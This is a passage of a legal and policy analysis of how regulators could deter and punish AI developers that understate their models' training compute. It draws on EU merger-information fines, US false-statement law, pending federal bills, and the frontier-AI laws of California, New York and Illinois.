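Facebook's fine came to about $120 million, according to *EU fines Facebook 110 mn euros over 'misleading' info in WhatsApp takeover* (2017). That was 0.43% of Facebook's 2016 turnover, which Daily Research News reports as $27.6 billion, and less than half the maximum fine. It was about 0.6% of WhatsApp's $19 billion purchase price.

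Facebook kept WhatsApp. In 2014 the Commission had found the deal acceptable whether or not Facebook could match user accounts across the two services.

### General Electric and LM Wind, 2019

On 11 January 2017, General Electric (GE) notified the European Commission of its purchase of LM Wind Power, a maker of wind turbine blades. GE said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. But three weeks earlier it had written to potential customers offering a new turbine, which turned out to be a 12-megawatt model. The Commission needed to know about new turbines because GE might later refuse to sell LM's blades to competing manufacturers.

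The Commission learned of the error nine days later, from an unsolicited letter. The sender was a buyer of offshore turbines that was already in contact with officials about another merger. It wrote that GE had shared its plans and that it now saw GE as a future supplier and a bidder for its projects. The European Commission's *Case M.8436* (2019), the full decision on the fine, concludes that the Commission would probably not have discovered the error without this letter. The Commission then asked GE for details and received more than 350 internal documents within two weeks. GE withdrew its notification, filed a corrected one on 13 February and got its clearance in March. The false statement delayed the clearance by about a month and brought GE no benefit.

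The Commission found that GE had been negligent and fined it 52 million euros in April 2019, two years and three months after the notification. GE's 2018 turnover was 103 billion euros, so the maximum fine, 1% of turnover, was 1.03 billion euros, and the actual fine was 0.05% of turnover. Bloomberg's *GE Fined $58 Million as EU Cracks Down on Bad Merger Info* gives the price of LM Wind as 1.5 billion euros, so the fine was 3.5% of the price.

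GE had turned down a cooperation procedure, and the Commission found no mitigating circumstances. It gave GE no credit for apologising, accepting responsibility, refiling quickly or relying on its lawyers. The fine was probably low because the Commission considered the value of the deal and how much of GE's turnover came from the business in question. A large technology group could likewise argue that its AI models bring in only a small share of its turnover. If Alphabet were fined the same percentage of turnover as GE, it would pay about $200 million on its 2025 revenue, a sixtieth of the AI Act's maximum.

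### Sigma-Aldrich, 2021

The Sigma-Aldrich case is the closest of the three to a false compute report, because the company hid something that would have created an obligation. In 2015 the German company Merck was buying Sigma-Aldrich, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals. To get the Commission's clearance, Merck offered to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's chemicals business, which Honeywell later bought. The Commission asked which research projects related to that business. In three submissions in June 2015, Sigma-Aldrich left out iCap, a new cap for chemical bottles. According to the European Commission's *Case M.8181 Merck / Sigma-Aldrich* (2021), the company had identified iCap as a related project in less than two hours and then decided on a call not to disclose it.

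The law firm Slaughter and May (2021) reports that a third party's complaint exposed the project while the sale was under way. The Commission told the companies in July 2016 that it was investigating, but did not fine Sigma-Aldrich until May 2021, almost six years after the submissions. Some of that time went on arguments over documents, as Merck and Sigma-Aldrich at first claimed legal privilege over 43,000 of them and eventually reduced the number to 7,980.

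The Commission found that Sigma-Aldrich had acted "intentionally or at least negligently", but also described the omission as part of a strategy. In a December 2015 email, an employee advised against doing anything "visible" with iCap for at least six months, because Honeywell could still ask for more assets. The Commission fined the company 7.5 million euros, or 0.36% of its 2014 turnover of 2.1 billion euros. The maximum was about 21 million euros. The fine was about 0.05% of the roughly $17 billion that Merck paid for the company.

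Merck kept part of the benefit of not disclosing iCap. Three months after the companies learned of the investigation, Sigma-Aldrich gave Honeywell a free licence to the technology. Because the licence was not exclusive, Merck could still use iCap, and it launched products with the cap in 2018. If Sigma-Aldrich had disclosed the project in 2015, Merck might have lost it entirely. The Commission did not count the licence in the company's favour because it came after the investigation had begun.

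### How the fines compare

| Company | Fine (million euros) | Share of turnover | Share of the 1% maximum | Share of deal value | Time from false statement to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 110 | 0.43% | 43% | 0.6% | 2 years 9 months |
| GE | 52 | 0.05% | 5% | 3.5% | 2 years 3 months |
| Sigma-Aldrich | 7.5 | 0.36% | 36% | 0.05% | 5 years 11 months |

No obvious rule explains these fines. Facebook cooperated and still paid a larger share of its turnover than Sigma-Aldrich, which fought the case and may have acted deliberately. The value of the deal does not explain the pattern either. Sigma-Aldrich asked for consistency with the earlier cases, saying that the Commission had applied factors of 0.22% to Facebook and 0.05% to GE. The Commission answered that its earlier fines do not bind it.

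As a share of turnover, Facebook's fine was about twice the 0.22%. The Commission probably applied the factor twice, since it treated the statement in the form and the same statement in the reply as separate infringements. Under the AI Act, it might also treat a missing notification and a false answer as separate infringements.

The Commission can also revoke a clearance that rests on incorrect information. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, it has done so only once, in 1999, for the merger of the drug companies Sanofi and Synthélabo, which it later cleared with conditions.

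### Cases since 2021

In autumn 2026 the Commission fined the Irish building materials company Kingspan 40 million euros for incorrect and misleading information about its planned purchase of a Slovenian manufacturer, as Law360's *Kingspan Fined €40M Over Misleading EU Merger Info* reports. The review took place in 2021, and Kingspan had abandoned the deal, so it paid the fine without having gained anything. The fine was roughly 0.5% of Kingspan's 2024 turnover of about 8.6 billion euros, a share close to Facebook's.

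A case against the American investment firm KKR over its 22 billion euro purchase of Telecom Italia's fixed-line network is still open. The Commission cleared the purchase in May 2024, opened an investigation in July 2025 and sent formal charges in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *KKR Sent Formal Objection by EU Over Information Provided in NetCo Deal* (2026). The charges concern the terms of long-term agreements that give other operators access to the network. Telecompaper's *EU charges KKR with providing 'incorrect or misleading' information during NetCo buy* reports that several of those operators had complained.

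The Commission's first fine for incomplete information in a cartel investigation was much smaller. In September 2025, the Commission fined Eurofield, an artificial turf maker, and its former parent company a total of about 172,000 euros, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025). Officials noticed the gaps by comparing Eurofield's answers with documents from unannounced inspections, according to CDE Almería's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*.

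The Eurofield case is also relevant to whether a parent company's turnover would count under the AI Act. The Commission fined the company that owned Eurofield at the time of the infringement. Sigma-Aldrich was still independent when it made its false submissions, so the Commission checked the fine only against Sigma-Aldrich's own turnover, although Merck had since bought it. If the Commission took the same approach to AI providers, a group that owned a developer when the developer filed a false report could be liable, but a later buyer's turnover might not raise the maximum fine.

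### The example developer at these rates

If fined the same share of turnover as Facebook, the example developer would pay 87 million for a false report that gained it 400 million. The break-even detection probability would be 82% if detection also removed the gain. If the developer kept the gain, the false report would be profitable even if detection were certain.

The AI Act's maximum fine is three times merger law's, so the Commission might impose the same fraction of the maximum as in merger cases instead of the same share of turnover. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that a company caught misreporting loses what it gained.

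| Fine modelled on | Same share of turnover (million) | Break-even p | Same fraction of the maximum (million) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 87 | 82% | 261 | 61% |
| Sigma-Aldrich | 72 | 85% | 215 | 65% |
| GE | 10 | 98% | 30 | 93% |

Even the largest of these fines is below 400 million, so a developer that kept its gain would profit in every row. Delay weakens the fines further. Suppose the Commission took as long as it did with Facebook, and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year. Losing the gain and paying a fine of 87 million would then cost the developer the equivalent of 375 million today. That is less than the 400 million gained, so lying would be profitable even if detection were certain. With a fine of 261 million, lying would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 79%.

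### Where the comparison is weak

It is unclear whether the Commission would raise its fines in line with the ceiling. Merger law has a separate ceiling of 10% of turnover for more serious breaches, such as completing a deal without clearance, whereas the AI Act has a single ceiling for all fines on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission may therefore want to reserve the highest fines for providers whose models cause serious harm. But a provider that reports a false compute figure has usually also failed to make a required notification and neglected its safety duties, and the Commission could punish those breaches too.

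The merger fines may also be low partly because the false statements changed little. Facebook and GE would have received clearance anyway. A developer that falsely claims to be below the threshold escapes duties it would otherwise have, which is a reason to fine it more. Yet the omission in the Sigma-Aldrich case did change the outcome, and the fine was still about a third of the maximum.

In the GE decision, the Commission held that companies have a "very high responsibility" to report research projects accurately, because often only they can supply the information. Developers are often the only source of information about their training compute too, so the same reasoning would count against a developer that misreported it.

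The biggest difference between these merger cases and training compute reports is how easily false information can be detected. A potential customer exposed GE, a third party exposed Sigma-Aldrich, and competing operators complained about KKR. Such outsiders have a reason to follow a merger review and often know some of the facts. GE also had to show customers its turbine to sell it, and Facebook had to reveal account matching to use it. A developer, however, can sell a model for years without telling customers how much compute went into it. Competitors can guess the figure from the model's performance, but they would struggle to prove it. The people who know it are mostly employees and suppliers of chips or computing power, and they may have little to gain from speaking up.

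Even in merger control, the known cases include only false statements that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often false statements go undetected. The Commission caught Eurofield without an outside tip, but it used documents from unannounced inspections, which it has no power to carry out under the AI Act.

The Commission also has more leverage before a merger closes. GE could not complete its purchase without clearance, so it had a strong reason to hand over its documents quickly. The Commission investigated Sigma-Aldrich after the deal had closed, and the case took years. A developer with a model already on the market would be in Sigma-Aldrich's position, and could keep earning money from the model while disputing each request.

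## US federal reporting rules and the crime of false statement

No US federal law in force in December 2026 requires developers to report their training compute. Such a requirement existed for about a year under President Biden, and Congress is considering several bills that would place new duties on developers. But anyone who knowingly gives a federal agency a false figure may be committing a crime, even if the agency had no right to demand the figure. The fine can be as high as twice the gain from the crime, and the people responsible can go to prison, a penalty the EU's AI Act does not include.

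### A reporting duty that lasted about a year

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report on their training activities, protections against theft of the model and safety test results.

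The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The department could therefore have compared a developer's claim to be below the threshold with its cluster's capacity.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months, and answer the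 bureau's questions within 30 days. After its first notification, it would have had to send an update or a confirmation in each of the next seven quarters. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The proposed rule never became final.

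A court could apparently have fined a company up to $200,000, or twice its gain if that was more, for wilfully failing to report. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555, the part of the Defense Production Act that covers information, the offence carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The example developer's gain of $400 million is 40,000 times that fine. But 18 U.S.C. 3571, the general law on federal fines, raises the maximum for older offences unless Congress has specifically exempted them, and the Defense Production Act contains no such exemption for this offence.

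Failing to report was still a lesser offence than lying, which carries up to five years in prison. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and wanted to claim 0.9 × 10^26 would have started by filing nothing, as it would in the EU. But if it had already notified the bureau about an earlier model, it would have had to repeat the lie in a written confirmation every quarter.

### What applies in December 2026

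On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order on advanced AI. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes it as an attempt to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and protect information systems. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Two months later, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues wrote a letter complaining that the government's standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

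The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

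The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but no date is set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will assess whether the controls work, and the companies they check will pay them.

Neither the accord nor the published summaries of the June order mention a compute figure. Without a federal threshold, a developer has little to gain from understating its compute to a federal agency. Officials might still ask for the figure during a voluntary review, or a company might offer it to show that its model is unremarkable. State laws do use compute thresholds, but a false report to a state regulator normally falls under state law.

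### Daily penalties in the pending bills

The bill closest to a federal compute rule is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine developers at least $1 million per day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would also have to hand over training data, model weights and architectural details on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could use these to work out the parameter and token counts and estimate the training compute themselves.

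Other bills focus on what models can do. A July bill text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. S.5061, a Warner bill analysed by King & Spalding, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day. A developer could not avoid a duty that depends only on capability by understating compute.

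The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers' risk policies (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), but these assessments need not check compute.

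A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, addresses lying more directly. Roll Call reports that developers would owe up to $1 million a day for material misrepresentations or for failing to comply with the audit requirements. Outside verifiers would check each large developer twice a year and send the results to the government.

Senators Brian Schatz and Warner introduced another bill on 24 September. Mills puts its maximum penalty at $250,000 per violation per day, but this figure may be unreliable because the same article misdates the EU's first information requests. Also on 24 September, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies. Any of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

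The table shows how much the example developer would pay at these daily rates if a single violation lasted two years and the government collected the full amount.

| Daily penalty | Bill | Total after two years (million) | Break-even p if detection removes the gain | Break-even p if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | S.5061 (minimum) | 73 | 84.6% | none |
| $250,000 | Schatz and Warner (maximum, as reported) | 182.5 | 68.7% | none |
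| $1 million | FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act (maximum), Risk Evaluation Act (minimum) | 730 | 35.4% | 54.8% |

The penalty takes 400 days to match the $400 million gain at $1 million a day, and almost 11 years at $100,000 a day. A full year at $1 million a day would cost Alphabet about 0.09% of its 2025 revenue, though Biometric Update considers that rate enough to hurt even the largest companies.

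Daily penalties have an advantage over a fixed fine because they keep growing, which gives the developer a reason to correct its figure early. A fixed fine loses value to the regulator the longer a case takes. But daily penalties would apply only if a court accepted that the violation continues. It might well do so for a missing registration, but it could treat a false statement in a letter as a single act, completed on the day the company sent it.

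### What prosecutors have to prove

Lying to the federal government is already a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. In any matter within federal jurisdiction, the law covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, uses a false document, or hides a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The statement does not have to be under oath. The maximum prison term is five years in most cases.

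A claim of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP is false if the company's logs show 1.5 × 10^26. A company that says nothing about its compute is harder to prosecute. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned an official's convictions for concealment because he had no clear legal duty to disclose what he left out. Since no federal rule now requires a compute report, a developer that never mentions its compute is probably safe from prosecution under the false statement law.

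The falsehood also has to be material, meaning it could influence a decision by the agency receiving it. The Supreme Court applied this test in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) and held that the jury must decide whether a statement meets it. If a law attached duties to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a false claim that a model was below that threshold would easily be material. In a voluntary review, prosecutors would have to show that the figure could have affected an agency decision, such as which models to test.

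Section 1001 covers only false statements made "knowingly and wilfully". The speaker must have known that the statement was false and, as the Justice Department accepted before the Supreme Court in 2014, that making it was unlawful. They need not have known which law they were breaking. A developer that carelessly reports the wrong figure could therefore face a fine under the AI Act but not a conviction under section 1001.

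Federal jurisdiction is the easiest element to prove when a company writes directly to an agency. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had phoned the FBI and falsely reported that his wife had been kidnapped, because he wanted help finding her. The Supreme Court held that the law applied, even though nobody had required him to call, because investigating kidnappings was part of the FBI's job. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Court refused to make an exception for a union officer who had simply answered "no" when investigators at his home asked whether he had taken money from an employer. His lie did not mislead the investigators, who already had evidence that he had taken the money.

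A lie to an outside auditor is less certain to count as a federal false statement. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor lied on a security form that his employer passed on to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved. Under the White House accord, however, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. If nothing is passed on to a federal agency, a false compute figure given to an auditor may not be a federal matter. The Great American AI Act would make prosecution easier by requiring verifiers to send their results to the government. For financial audits, Congress addressed the problem directly in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to prohibit officers and directors from misleading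 their company's auditors.

### A fine of twice the gain

The ordinary maximum fine for a federal felony is $500,000 for a company and $250,000 for a person. But 18 U.S.C. 3571 also allows a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence or twice the loss to others, whichever is greater. Under that rule, the example developer's maximum fine would be 800 million, more than the 600 million it could owe under the AI Act.

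| Fine | Amount (million) | Break-even p if detection removes the gain | Break-even p if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum for a company | 0.5 | 99.9% | none |
| Equal to the gain | 400 | 50% | 100% |
| Twice the gain | 800 | 33.3% | 50% |

A fine of twice the gain has the same break-even points, 33% and 50%, however large the gain is. Lawmakers therefore do not have to guess in advance what a false report will be worth, as they do with fixed maximum fines and caps based on turnover. Such a fine also works for a start-up with a small turnover and a large gain, as long as the company can pay.

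Prosecutors would have to prove the gain at trial. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a gas company had stored mercury without a permit, an offense with a maximum fine of $50,000 for each day of violation. The Supreme Court held that a jury, not the judge, must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, such as the number of days. For a false compute report, prosecutors would therefore need to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the developer gained $400 million in avoided costs and earlier sales. The developer would argue that it would have sold the model anyway. If that argument succeeded, the maximum could fall to $500,000 for each false statement. A judge may also set aside the gain calculation if it would complicate or prolong sentencing too much.

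Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX included a fine based on the company's gain. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the aircraft's flight-control software, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, the estimated amount it had saved by avoiding flight-simulator training for pilots. The federal sentencing guidelines gave a range of one to two times the gain, and the Justice Department accepted the minimum. Boeing also paid much larger sums to airlines and to the families of people killed in two crashes, but a false compute report that harmed nobody would not lead to such payments. At Boeing's rate, the example developer would be fined $400 million. If it also lost its gain, deterring it would require a detection probability of at least 50%. If it kept its gain, even certain detection would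 only make it break even.

Prosecutors must also usually bring a federal charge within five years of the offence. For a false statement, that period normally starts when the company makes the statement.

### How a company answers for its employees

A company can commit a federal crime through any employee, however junior, who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court established this principle in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). If an engineer at the example developer lowers the utilisation figure so that the model can ship on time, and the company sends that figure to an agency, the company may be guilty even if its directors knew nothing about it.

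The law is less clear when nobody at the company knows the whole truth. One team might know the size of the main run and another how much compute went into synthetic data, while the lawyer who writes to the agency knows neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. But in a civil case against the contractor SAIC in 2010, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to combine innocent employees' knowledge into a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors would therefore have a much safer case if at least one person knew that the reported figure was false, and a company could make such a person harder to find by dividing up the work.

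### Ambiguous rules, honest estimates and proof of knowledge

If a regulator sets a compute threshold without a rule for counting compute, false reports may be hard to prosecute, as a 2021 case about bank loans suggests. Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, had to tell regulators how many of its loans were past due. It left out loans that had reached their end date if the borrowers were still paying interest and the bank was arranging extensions. A jury convicted four executives, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia overturned the false statement convictions in *United States v. Harra*. The court held that when a reporting rule is ambiguous, prosecutors must either rule out every other reasonable reading or prove that the statement was also false under those readings.

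Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold as a number of operations without explaining which operations to count. Suppose the example developer spent 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP on its main run and 0.6 × 10^26 on generating synthetic data, and reported only the main run. In the EU, that report would be wrong under the Commission's guidelines. Under the executive order, the developer could have argued that generating data is not training, and *Harra* suggests that this might have been enough for an acquittal. By contrast, a claim of 24% utilisation when the logs show 40% is false under any counting rule.

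A partial figure can also be literally true. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans disputed his debt by mentioning only the first loan, of $110,000. The Supreme Court held that the law used against him, which covers false statements to banks and their regulators, does not apply to statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 is broader and also covers fraudulent statements and concealment. The ruling may therefore not protect a developer that says "our pre-training run took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP" and leaves out its other training compute. An agency can avoid the argument by asking for the total, listing what it must include and asking whether the company has left anything out.

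An estimate can be badly wrong and still be honest. In *United States v. Paulus* (2018), a Kentucky heart doctor was accused of exaggerating how blocked his patients' arteries were so that he could bill for unnecessary procedures. The trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict, reasoning that a reading of a scan is an opinion and cannot be false. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a doctor who sees one degree of blockage and writes down another has lied about a fact. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who calculates 1.5 × 10^26 and writes 0.9 × 10^26.

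But in 2020 the same court ordered a new trial in the case because the defence had not learned of a review by the hospital's consultants that found far fewer errors than the government's experts had. A developer would likewise look for an expert whose estimate came close to its own. An auditor's own estimate of the total can show that a figure is wrong, but the developer's internal calculation is much better evidence that it lied.

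Even a written admission may not prove that someone lied deliberately. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told a colleague in a 2016 message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud, arguing that he then failed to tell the FAA what he had learned about the software. His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022, after Boeing had already paid its penalty for the same deception. An employee who passes on a compute figure from another team could offer Forkner's defence.

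If these difficulties cut the chance of proof from 70% to 30%, the detection probability would fall from 21% to 9%, as in the example of the EU's 30% margin. The example developer would then gain 292 million on average by lying, even if it had to forfeit the whole gain and pay a fine of twice that amount when caught.

### A named officer's signature

A regulator could make it easier to prove that a false compute figure was reported knowingly by requiring a named officer to sign it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does this for the accounts of public companies by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each periodic report. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

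Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge, was acquitted in 2005. He ran HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and several testified against him, but the jury accepted that they might have deceived him too. His signature proved that he was responsible for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false.

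Research on the effects of executive certification is mixed. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices and trading reacted no differently whether or not a company certified on time. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang et al., 2006) found that certifying companies gained value. Both studies measure what investors believed, which is only indirect evidence of whether executives reported more honestly.

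*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the law passed, companies relied less on accounting choices to improve their profits and more on real business decisions that were harder to punish, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The law changed many things at once, including the rules for auditors, and it followed a series of scandals, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signature. Developers might respond similarly, by moving compute into categories that the counting rule exempts.

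A signature would probably be more useful for compute reports than for company accounts, because a training run has a few main inputs and a small group of people who know them, whereas a chief executive can plausibly fail to understand thousands of accounting entries. The head of the training team could sign for the chips, dates and utilisation, and a senior officer could sign that the total includes everything on the agency's list. A warning above the signature that false statements are a crime would also help prosecutors prove wilfulness. Signing would be a small burden for an honest company.

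### Does prison deter where fines cannot?

Prison directly punishes the people who decided to lie, who may lose little if the company pays a fine out of its shareholders' money. It also works when a company has too few assets to pay a large fine, which is Polinsky and Shavell's argument for prison.

But prosecutors often punish the company alone. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett studied about 300 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which companies avoided conviction by settling with federal prosecutors. Prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of these cases, and many of those charged were not senior. Garrett could count only the cases that prosecutors pursued, so the share of all corporate crimes that lead to charges against individuals is probably lower.

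Volkswagen's diesel fraud is a fairly close parallel to a false compute report, since the company gave US regulators false technical information for years. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years. US prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

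The threat of prison may therefore be strongest for employees who have the least to gain. Suppose the detection probability is 21%, prosecutors charge the person responsible in a third of the cases they prove, and half of those charged go to prison. The chance of prison is then 3.5%. An engineer who expects a $50,000 bonus from the false report should refuse if avoiding prison is worth more than about $1.4 million to them, as it would be to many people. An executive whose shares would rise by $20 million should refuse only if avoiding prison is worth more than about $570 million. These numbers are invented, except for the one-third charging rate, which comes from Garrett. The calculation also leaves out the career damage that a criminal charge does even without a conviction.

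An engineer's refusal can stop a false report, because the company needs someone to alter the logs or sign the estimate. Criminal law also gives investigators tools that the European Commission lacks under the AI Act. A grand jury can order employees to hand over records and testify, a judge can authorise a search of the company's offices, and prosecutors can offer a junior employee leniency in return for evidence against a senior one. These tools raise the chance of proving a false report, but investigators first need a reason to suspect one. University researchers provided that reason in the Volkswagen case by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, but no outsider can measure a finished model's training compute so directly.

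## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but none of their laws requires a developer to report a model's training compute. Each developer decides for itself whether a model is above the threshold and files nothing about a model it decides is below. The fixed fine for wrongly failing to file is $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in two of the states.

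California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its registration duty also starts on 1 January 2027, and its audits start a year later.

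### What developers have to file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

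| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Published report on each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Compute figure | No | No | No |
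| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a state office for registration | Attorney general, and the emergency management agency for registration |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Fine for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

In the framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The report on each model gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

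The example developer has a turnover of 20 billion, so it easily passes the revenue test. Its model falls outside these laws only because the developer claims to have used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^26. Smaller companies must publish a basic report on each frontier model, but in all three states the million-dollar fines apply only to large developers.

All three laws count compute from the original training run together with compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. They do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the compute used to generate it. A developer could have made the same argument under Executive Order 14110, but not under the European Commission's guidelines.

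### When the false report is silence

Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. All three laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The example developer might not break this rule by publicly claiming 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, because the claim concerns the model's size rather than its risks. An attorney general could argue that the claim misleads people about how the company manages risk. This argument would be stronger if the company already had a framework for its other frontier models and said the new model fell outside it, because that is a statement about complying with the framework.

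Failing to publish a required document is easier to punish than making a false statement. A large developer that releases a frontier model without publishing a report on it has broken the law even if it never said anything false. The clauses that set the fines do not mention intent, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. The attorney general would have to show that the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the standard of proof in a civil case is usually "more likely than not", which is much lower than in a federal prosecution for false statements. Honest developers that miscalculate are also liable, although the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

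Even a leading model can legitimately fall outside these laws, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did. An attorney general who sees no report for a powerful new model therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the developer stayed below the threshold or crossed it and is hiding the fact.

### How an attorney general could find out

California's SB 53 has no routine check on training compute. However, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, considering whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report treats the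 question of which companies to cover as still open and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

An employee could tell the attorney general about a false compute report. SB 53 protects employees who report violations if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who ran the training may not fit that description, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Illinois has similar rules, while New York's RAISE Act has none of its own. None of the three laws offers a reward for reporting.

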